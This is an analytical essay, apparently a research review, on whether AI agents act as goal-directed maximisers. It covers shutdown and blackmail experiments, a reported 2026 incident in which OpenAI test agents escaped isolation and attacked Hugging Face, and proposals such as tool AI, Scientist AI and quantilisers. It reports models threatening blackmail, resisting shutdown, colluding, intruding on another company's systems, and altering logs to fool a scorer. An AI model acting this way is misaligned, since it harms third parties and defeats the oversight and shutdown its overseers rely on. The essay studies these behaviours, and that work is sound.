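Most language agents start with a model that learned to predict text. Training reduces the model's loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next. If the next word is "stamp" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.69. The text already exists, so nothing the model outputs can make it easier to predict. The objective scores only predictions, not states of the world, so this stage doesn't reward the model for changing the world.

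A predictor can still produce the words of somebody who has goals. To continue a story about a ruthless stamp collector, it may have to work out what such a person would do next. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* makes a similar point about systems that imitate people. Such a system tries to act as the person would, and it forecasts and ranks consequences only if imitating the person involves reproducing how they imagine consequences and choose between them.

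Reinforcement learning on long tasks starts with a model trained on human writing, but rewards it for results. If a developer rewards a coding assistant only when the finished program works, training can strengthen any of the hundreds of actions the assistant took along the way, whether or not a person would have taken them. The assistant may learn a general skill of achieving assigned results, a set of good working habits, or a way to satisfy the grader.

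Developers commonly limit the change by penalising the new policy for moving away from the original predictor. For a plan that the new policy is certain to follow, the usual penalty is $\beta \ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave the plan and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the plan had a one-in-a-million chance and $\beta$ is 0.01, the penalty is about 0.14. Training favours the plan if it gains more reward than that. The penalty is the same for a harmless plan and a disastrous one if the predictor gave them the same probability.

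Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this safeguard could fail for very capable systems. A good predictor must give some probability to things it can't rule out, especially in unfamiliar situations, and a powerful optimiser can use this to do something no person would do. The researchers think present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the problem could matter in practice. In theory, replacing the rule in the title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do" could avoid the problem, because the predictor's uncertainty would then count as a reason for restraint.

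### Do long tasks require something like wanting?

Soares and Yudkowsky think that training for difficult enough work will produce goal-directed systems anyway. *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "want" to mean reliably steering towards an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. The definition makes no claim about feelings. In an earlier example, Soares noted that we wouldn't normally say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry to fill itself with apples and plugged itself in.

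In 2023 Soares argued that being good at long tasks and wanting things in this sense are almost the same property. Long tasks run into problems that nobody foresaw, and a system that drifts towards a new target after each one won't finish. Suppose a task has 100 steps, with a 5% chance of a serious obstacle at each step. A system that never recovers from an obstacle will finish about 0.6% of the time. One that gets past nine obstacles in ten and returns to the task will finish about 61% of the time.

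Soares also claims that a system's target may differ from the one its developers trained for. Early humans wanted food, warmth and admiration, which led them to have many descendants. People later invented birth control, which showed that they had never been aiming at descendants as such. If a trained system has its own mixture of targets and is very good at getting past obstacles, he expects it to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

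Chess programs seem to be a counterexample. They respond to whatever an opponent does and steer the game towards checkmate, but they don't try to keep anyone from switching them off. Soares accepts that they want to win in his limited sense, and regards wanting as a matter of degree. One defender of his view added that a chess program's inputs and outputs restrict what it can learn to value. If developers used extreme pressure to train a model that knew a great deal about the world and could output any text never to lose at chess, it might find ways to avoid losing other than playing well.

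A critic answered that the result would be a general model that was also very good at chess, unless developers deliberately rewarded it for things like threatening opponents. Another participant pointed out that the easiest way never to lose is to refuse to play. The defender conceded that the example was badly specified, but still thought that strong optimisation of a loosely bounded goal was dangerous. On either view, the outcome depends on which actions the system can try during training and which of them earn reward, and skill at chess doesn't determine either.

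Soares's argument is strongest for persistence within a task. A coding assistant that gets past a failed installation, a missing file and a misleading error message wants working code in his sense, at least until it finishes. It doesn't follow that the assistant wants anything between tasks, or that it will treat its user as an obstacle. Developers can tell the assistant to stop during some training tasks and give it a low reward if it continues. It might then learn to stop whenever a user asks, or only in situations like those in training, and either behaviour would earn the same reward during training.

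## Do today's AI agents behave like maximisers?

A coding assistant that gets past a failed installation and a misleading error message is persistent, but there could be several reasons for this. It might be a global maximiser, with an objective that it takes into every situation, as the stamp-collecting device does. It might be engaged in narrow task pursuit, seeking only to complete its assigned task, or to score well on it, until the run ends. Or its behaviour might come mostly from habit, chance or the wording of the prompt. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on language models that help distinguish these explanations, and a serious incident in July 2026 added evidence from outside the laboratory.

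### The loop in a language agent

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests language agents in a small simulated world of blocks, where the loop is easy to see. The model receives general instructions and a task, such as building the highest possible tower from two blocks. It writes out its reasoning and ends with one action, such as measuring block A. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the text so far and produces its next action.

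The growing text, which engineers call the context, is the history $h_t$. The actions are the commands in the model's output, usually called tool calls, and the observations are their results. The prompt states the task in words. The network assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs.

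No step in the agent's loop calculates $U(s)$, and even when the model compares options in writing, its next action doesn't have to follow from the comparison. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then used the single measurements anyway and built a poor tower. A maximiser that judged more measurements worthwhile would have taken them.

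### Do agents use all their abilities?

A poor tower could reflect a lack of skill or a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by comparing an agent's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

A goal-directedness (GD) score of 1 means that the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose there are five blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 17 cm but it averages 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over chance out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

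To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues gave it each part of the task separately. Measurements in this world are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, but the average of nine is typically off by 0.3 cm. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated a height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated heights that accurately during the full task.

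The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, with 30 runs for each setting. In some tasks the agent had to build two towers of blocks of nearly equal height while a fifth of its actions failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness (a score of 1), especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the text didn't explain the difference.

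Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

These results support narrow task pursuit, with limited effort. They are poor evidence that the models maximise the assigned goal, because a maximiser would have kept measuring as long as that improved the tower. It is harder to rule out that the models maximise something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and such background goals would compete with precise block-stacking. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may understate how persistent later agents are.

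### Consistent answers about what is better

An agent could be lazy about an assigned task because it cares about something else. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had deliberately given the models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and required each model to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome. The chance that a model picks $x$ over $y$ then depends on how far apart the two means are, compared with the spread:

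$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \text{chance of picking } x = \Phi(z)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $x$ has mean 1, $y$ has mean 0 and both have variance 1, this formula predicts that the model will choose $x$ about 76% of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's answers, the closer those answers come to following a single ranking.

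The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one that costs the stamp trader money, whereas answering by coin flip would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models also gave gambles ratings closer to the average utility of the possible prizes, as an expected-utility maximiser would. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the activity inside the networks.

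Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which resembles the instrumental goal of keeping one's objective. But they also tended to give lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

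The coherence argument would lead us to expect consistent answers, but this method can't directly reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. A model that has no preference between ten stamps and six coins must still answer "A" or "B".

Later work also disputes how consistent the answers are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the rankings held up under superficial changes to the prompt, including translation into seven languages, but argues that the context in which a model is deployed changes its preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gradually varied the content of the statements and checked whether preferences moved steadily in one direction. For example, a preference for saving lives should not weaken as the number of lives goes up. It concludes that models are substantially less coherent than earlier work suggested. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*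 (2026) cites several studies in which a model's apparent values depended on how researchers asked, or differed from its choices.

A related problem affects software that puts an explicit utility function into the loop. Some agents ask a language model how much their user would pay for various items, fit a utility function to the replies, and act on it. If the replies are consistent, a model that estimates a user would pay £10 for one album and £6 for another should also estimate that the user would pay £4 to exchange the second for the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested such replies and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The replies are estimates of a person's preferences, not evidence of the model's own, but a maximiser built on them would inherit their contradictions.

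### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to connect rankings with behaviour. They asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still a stated choice, and the argument about danger requires preferences that also influence what a system does when nobody asks about them.

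Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first repeated the preference questions and obtained rankings that predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model ranked high, and the other named one it ranked low. A panel of other language models judged the entries without seeing the prompts. Zhou and Ackerman tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

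| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting entry |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, instead of no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator, instead of "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, instead of no mention of a cause | 40.5% |

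The first result is indistinguishable from 50%. The second shows that the models could have done better, and the fourth shows that they didn't simply ignore the consequences of winning. A global maximiser of the fitted utilities should have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked high, unless it thought effort made no difference or didn't believe in the sponsor. The simplest explanation is that the ranking describes how a model answers questions about outcomes and has little influence on how well it writes an essay.

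Models' preferences may influence other outputs. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found models' preferences reflected in their advice about donations and in which requests they refused. Those outputs are also judgements about what is good, so they are much closer to the original preference questions. Overall, the preference studies support neither global maximisation nor narrow task pursuit. The models' answers were fairly orderly, but asking for more effort improved their work more than anything they supposedly wanted.

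### A wrong goal, or a mess?

When a system does something its developers didn't intend, its mistakes may reveal whether it has a goal. A system that consistently pursues the wrong objective should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a system without a stable objective should go wrong in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

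$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose three assistants should each order 20 stamps. The first always orders 30, so its squared bias is $10^2 = 100$, and its variance and incoherence are both 0. The second orders 10 half the time and 30 half the time. Its average is right, but its variance is 100 and its incoherence is 1. The third orders 20 half the time and 40 half the time, which gives a squared bias of 100, a variance of 100 and an incoherence of 0.5.

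In most tests, Hägele and colleagues gave a model each question at least 30 times. The tests covered difficult science, general knowledge, AI safety and repairs to real software. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Even among answers to the same question, variance made up a larger share of the error in longer answers than in shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar, so the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation.

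Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right direction sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

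Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that a language model is not an optimiser by default, and that vanishingly few of the ways such a system could behave would optimise one fixed objective. The rarity argument is weak by itself, because programs that can repair software are just as rare among possible programs, and developers found them by training for that ability. The measurements are better evidence against global maximisation in the models tested.

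A rise in variance's share of total error doesn't mean that consistent errors are becoming more common or more serious. If a model's total error falls from 100 to 10 while variance's share rises from 50% to 80%, the consistent part falls from 50 to 2. The remaining consistent errors could still be harmful.

The measure can also miss a stable aim. On the software tasks, it recorded which tests the finished code passed. An assistant that tried a different trick on each attempt to make its work look finished might pass different tests each time. Most of its error would then count as variance, even though its aim never changed. Hägele and colleagues raise a related limitation. They believe the objectives in their tasks matched what the developers wanted, but they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the consistent part of the error would come to dominate as models improve.

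### Blackmail and refusals to shut down

Other researchers put models in situations where a maximiser would have a reason to misbehave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the best-known case, a 2025 experiment on "agentic misalignment" by Lynch and colleagues. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

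A system with a goal of continuing to operate, or only of finishing its current work, would have a reason to resort to blackmail. But a model that had learned to continue stories might do so too, because the emails put a threat and a secret side by side, as a thriller would, and blackmail is a natural next scene. The episode therefore doesn't establish either global maximisation or narrow task pursuit. It does show that a model may choose a harmful means when its situation suggests one. A blackmail threat sent from a working email account would be just as real if the model were only playing a part.

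The 2026 shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues provides more evidence. As Thorstad describes it, they asked 13 leading models to solve a series of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

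The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind clarified the instructions differently, telling three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems. The resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace them. That explanation should have given a system that valued its own survival more reason to resist. But a system trying to finish a list of problems under two seemingly conflicting instructions could take it as confirmation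 that the shutdown was intended.

These results mostly support the explanation that the models were narrowly pursuing their tasks under ambiguous instructions. They also partly support Soares's prediction that a system good at getting past obstacles would treat shutdown as another obstacle. Three models did so by default, and one still did after an instruction that most people would find clear. But better instructions reduced the behaviour, and Soares's argument suggests that they would have had less effect on a strongly goal-directed system.

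Good behaviour after a clear instruction doesn't establish what an agent's objective is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success and compliance reveal less about systems' objectives as they become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may find it useful to look helpful.

### Thorstad's objection to the empirical case

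Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this gives us much reason to expect resistance in situations where continuing would lead to a permanent catastrophe for humanity. He gives four reasons:

- Nothing in the mathematics experiment involved a catastrophe, or any significant harm.
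- It was one study of one task.
- After the models received clearer instructions, the problem lay largely with one model out of 13, and other researchers already considered that model unusually risky.
- The DeepMind results suggest that clear instructions and reasons remove the resistance.

The last reason is the strongest. The first is correct but hard to remedy, because nobody can ethically run an experiment in which a model might cause a real catastrophe, so evidence about such cases will always be indirect. The third depends on which condition we look at, since three models resisted shutdown nearly every time when they hadn't been told to allow it. Whether that matters depends on how often people will remember to give the instruction.

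Thorstad explains the results by distinguishing two kinds of preference. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but prefers to drop them if he tells it to. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep working, but prefer to stop if someone asks it to. In the original version of the experiment, the models were told that a shutdown was coming but were not asked to allow it.

A request can also change what a system believes. If people urgently ask it to stop, that is evidence that continuing may do serious harm. This evidence will influence a system that cares about the harm or about people's wishes, but not Hay's device, which would only work out how the request affects the number of stamps. Thorstad replies that believers in AI risk must argue, rather than simply assume, that real systems will be this indifferent.

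Thorstad makes a similar point about Krakovna and Kramár's theorem, which treats all the goals that fit a system's training as equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake, even though the situation is new and they could do many other things with the snake. He thinks language models carry over what they have learned about theft in much the same way. In July 2026, however, a large group of agents took an action even though they had carried over the knowledge that it was wrong.

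### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to use a specified software weakness to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that served as proof of success. The agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used in the required way. Over several days, many agents broke out of their isolation, communicated with one another, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

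OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

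According to METR, the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they already had a way to produce the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Fortune (2026) had given a different motive in July, reporting that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

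Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems because of a false belief about how their work would be scored. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat. A stamp-collecting device that sends gibberish to printers fails harmlessly. These agents were wrong about the scorer, but they understood enough else to do damage.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on an assigned test, and METR found no sign of a plan beyond the tests in the messages and reasoning it describes. But they sought very general means, including information, access to other computers, administrator rights and help from other agents. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behaviour for a system with an ordinary goal, a wide range of possible actions and no legitimate way to succeed. The incident is therefore strong evidence for narrow task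 pursuit, and it shows that agents with a narrow aim can still seek general means. It is weak evidence for global maximisation, which would require the agents to carry an objective of their own from one task to the next.

### Other explanations for the attack

Ambiguous instructions explain little of the agents' behaviour in this attack, though they explain much of the shutdown experiment. In a report posted on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but still took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand joined in quickly, though at least one agent refused.

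This is a problem for Thorstad's comparison with the albino snake. He may be right that what models learn about wrongdoing carries over to new situations, but in this case recognising the wrong didn't determine what the agents did. Häggström had argued the same about an ideal maximiser, which could know that killing breaks the Ten Commandments and kill anyway.

Reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the intended work, fits the evidence better. The agents spent much of their effort making illegitimate results look legitimate. At least 20% of those METR studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small alterations. In the cases METR saw where agents explained this interest, they always wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not the people running the test. This resembles the coding assistant that learns to pursue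 passing tests instead of working code. Turner distinguishes that goal from wanting reward itself.

Maximising a score can't explain everything the agents did either. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that others could learn from the result. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they thought they had already spoiled their chances, but an agent that maximised only its own score would still have had no reason to help. METR thinks that agents joined the attack partly because they thought the shared research would be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". That inclination may have come from training in cooperation, or from the many human stories in which a group works together against an obstacle. Role-play could explain the agents' excitement on finding one another, but they still carried out a real intrusion.

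The incident also only partly fits the picture of AI failures as a mess. Many agents duplicated work, quarrelled or crashed their own systems, and METR couldn't determine how much the coordination helped overall. Yet over several days the agents worked on the same few approaches to the same problem, and together reached milestones that METR doubts a single agent could have reached. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging $E$ independent attempts divides variance by $E$ and leaves bias unchanged. Agents that check and reuse one another's results might get some of the same reduction in variance, which would make a group more consistent than its members. The group would then act consistently on whatever its members have in common, including a shared mistake.

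METR inferred the agents' motive mainly from their messages and the reasoning they wrote before acting. That is better evidence than most experiments offer, but written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read them, and those systems were often unreliable. They couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved. OpenAI limited the dates and questions they could investigate and could remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

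The agents' activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on 12 July, after they had found little there about the scorer. The drop doesn't settle whether they were interested in the scorer or in access for its own sake. Agents that valued access for itself would have carried on, but a large share of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had also ended by then for reasons METR doesn't know.

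The investigation also didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and that the company considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. A habit that appears in training and lasts for two months is more than an accident of one prompt. It could still be limited to cheating on impossible tests, in which case developers might remove it by training agents on solvable tasks with scorers that can't be fooled. Or it could be a more general willingness to do whatever a score requires. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected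 the attack as unsafe, but guardrails restrict an agent's actions without changing its goals.

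## Does removing part of the loop remove the danger?

Researchers have proposed restricting a system's actions with guardrails, weakening its search, making its objective uncertain, leaving gaps in its preferences, and shortening the period its objective covers. If one part of the loop caused all the danger, changing that part would remove it. Hay's stamp-collecting device makes this easy to test, because we can alter one step of its design and work out what it would then do.

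### A device that only gives advice

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) for ignoring the difference between tools and agents. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument at length. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and the person decides what to do. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. Nothing in its instructions would lead it to trick the driver, because they don't tell it to maximise anything through what it displays.

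Karnofsky thought that almost all software could report the best action instead of executing it, and that advanced AI would do so by default. Programmers would only have to change the instruction that executes the action.

If we change Hay's device like this, the collector's screen shows the bottom row of its table, which lists 90 billion stamps and an enormous string of packets that would produce them. If the screen also lists the shortages and deaths, almost any collector will choose another row. *Tools versus agents* gives a similar example, in which an AI asked to prevent human suffering produces one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases, and a person can reject the first.

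But deaths aren't part of the score, so nothing makes the device include them in its summary unless its designer required it. The collector can't find them by reading the packets himself, so he may not learn about deaths that would have changed his mind.

A commenter on Karnofsky's argument raised a less obvious problem. The tool could predict what would happen if somebody carried out a plan, or what would happen if the tool *displayed* it. If it scores plans in the second way, it is choosing messages for their effects on the reader. For example, if the collector is more likely to run a plan labelled "harmless", adding that label raises the expected number of stamps. The tool is then still an agent, acting through what it shows on the screen. To be safe, it must score plans by the predicted results of carrying them out, as well as lack an "execute" instruction.

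### Why people let tools act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents even if tools are safer. One reason is speed. Suppose a person's checks take up a share $h$ of the time needed for each decision, and the software becomes $s$ times faster. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If a person's checking takes up half the time in a process, making the software ten times faster speeds up the whole process only 1.8 times, and no improvement in the software can more than double the speed. The better the software gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. People may also stop being useful as checkers. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, gwern reports that by about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

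His other reason is that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. He also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decide to do nothing except answer. He notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also concerns only the best achievable performance, so we can't use it to work out how large the advantage will be in practice.

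Karnofsky had already answered the economic argument. He thought that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead of competitors would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was to stop people from doing it. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Yudkowsky doubted that developers would, or should, build general AI as a tool. The sceptics have been more accurate about what developers would build. Current coding assistants edit files and run commands themselves. People can still ask the same models for suggestions and carry them out by hand, as Karnofsky expected, but many let the assistants act instead.

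### Many services, or a predictor without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. He objects that studies of superintelligence usually picture it as the mind of a rational agent, an idea first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, would consist of many systems that each do a limited task. Developing new systems would be one of those tasks. Together, the systems could do anything a general agent could.

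The collector might use one service to find sellers, another to compare prices and another to make payments up to a limit. No service has the objective of filling the world with stamps or the job of taking over a printing works. The weakness is that somebody can build an agent from these tools, using a short program that repeatedly gets the next step towards more stamps from a planning service and passes it to whichever service can carry it out. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler's statement that he doesn't mean to dismiss concerns about agents.

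Bengio, Cohen and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and try to build a system with no goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, drop the preferences and limit its actions to giving probabilities. One component proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions.

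Scientist AI answers a question by averaging over every plausible theory. Suppose two theories about a factory's control system fit the evidence equally well. One implies that a certain command will injure somebody, and the other that it is harmless. A system that relies only on the second theory will report no danger, while the average gives a 50% chance of injury. People could therefore use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the estimated chance of harm exceeds, say, 1%. It would also block many harmless actions, including the factory command if the second theory is true.

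Bengio and colleagues add two protections against a system choosing messages for their effects. The training objective has only one best solution, the correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not pick a more influential answer. People can also ask the system to predict what would happen if it didn't exist. But real training only approximates the best solution. When the paper was written, researchers had tried its proposed methods for generating theories only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than leading AI models.

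Under this proposal, Hay's device would keep its model of the universe but lose the stamp counter and the ability to send packets. If the collector asked about the malicious software, the device would report a high probability of many deaths. But he could put the missing parts back. Armstrong's argument about attaching an Oracle to a goal applies here. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could keep asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have other software carry out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal safety argument that covers goals that might arise inside the predictor, but not the use of the predictor as part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) includes combining the predictor with agents in its plan, with Scientist AI supervising systems that do act.

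### When the answer is itself a plan

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), Veedrac argues that a system can be dangerous without acting or wanting anything. The example is a language model that only answers questions and has no memory between answers, no goals and no picture of itself as a real object. When its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

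The model gave this answer because a program that tries many ideas is a good way to get paperclips, and it could predict that such a program might work, not because it wanted to become an agent. In the story the user doesn't run the program. If he had, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders. Veedrac also describes a version in which copies of the model notice that they are badly coordinated, improve the program that runs them, and grow into something that threatens humanity. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it recommends calling a different model.

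Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from the quality of the plans, and that agents are only one thing good plans tend to include. One critic replied that the essay starts from a high-level intuition and presents it as an argument. The critic said that a system's agency and its optimising power are not independent on any reasonable definition, and that the essay's metaphors obscure this.

The criticism is fair when applied to the later parts of the story. Veedrac says that nothing in training had selected the model for answers far better than the text it learned from, and calls it pure coincidence that building an agent is such a good answer. Training a model to answer as a helpful person would does little to make it produce the plan that, of all possible plans, leads to the most paperclips. That would take some further pressure, such as training that rewards results or a user who keeps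 asking for something better. The first part of the story has held up better, since people now routinely ask for programs that call a language model.

Hay's device shows the argument at its strongest because it searches every plan. If it prints the best sequence and the collector sends it, the world gets as many stamps as in the original story. The collector protects the world only if he can recognise a bad plan and declines to run it.

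### Settling for less than the maximum

Another approach leaves the device free to act but doesn't require it to find the best action. A *satisficer* accepts any action whose expected score reaches some threshold. If the collector sets the threshold at 5,000 stamps, three of the five rows pass: the polite emails, the stolen card numbers and the malicious software. A device that picked among them at random would commit a serious crime two times out of three. A device that took the first acceptable row it found would be safe only if it looked at ordinary plans first. MIRI mentions another objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because building one is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

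Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser* in 2015 to deal with this. It starts from a trusted probability distribution $D$ over actions, such as how likely an ordinary person doing the task would be to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks at random from what remains. With $q = 0.1$, it imitates a person on one of the best tenth of their attempts, as judged by the objective. At $q = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions the person might take.

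The guarantee follows in two steps. The quantiliser discards the lower-scoring actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by $1/q$, so that they add up to 1 again. (An action on the boundary may get less.) No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm done by action $a$, including harm that the objective ignores. Then

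$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ causes at most ten times as much expected harm as sampling from the trusted distribution. The method is attractive because this limit holds even if nobody knows what the harms are or writes them down.

Here is the calculation for the stamp device, with invented probabilities for what an ordinary collector would do and invented units of harm.

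| Plan | Stamps | Harm | Ordinary collector | Quantiliser, $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bids | 900 | 0 | 85% | 0 |
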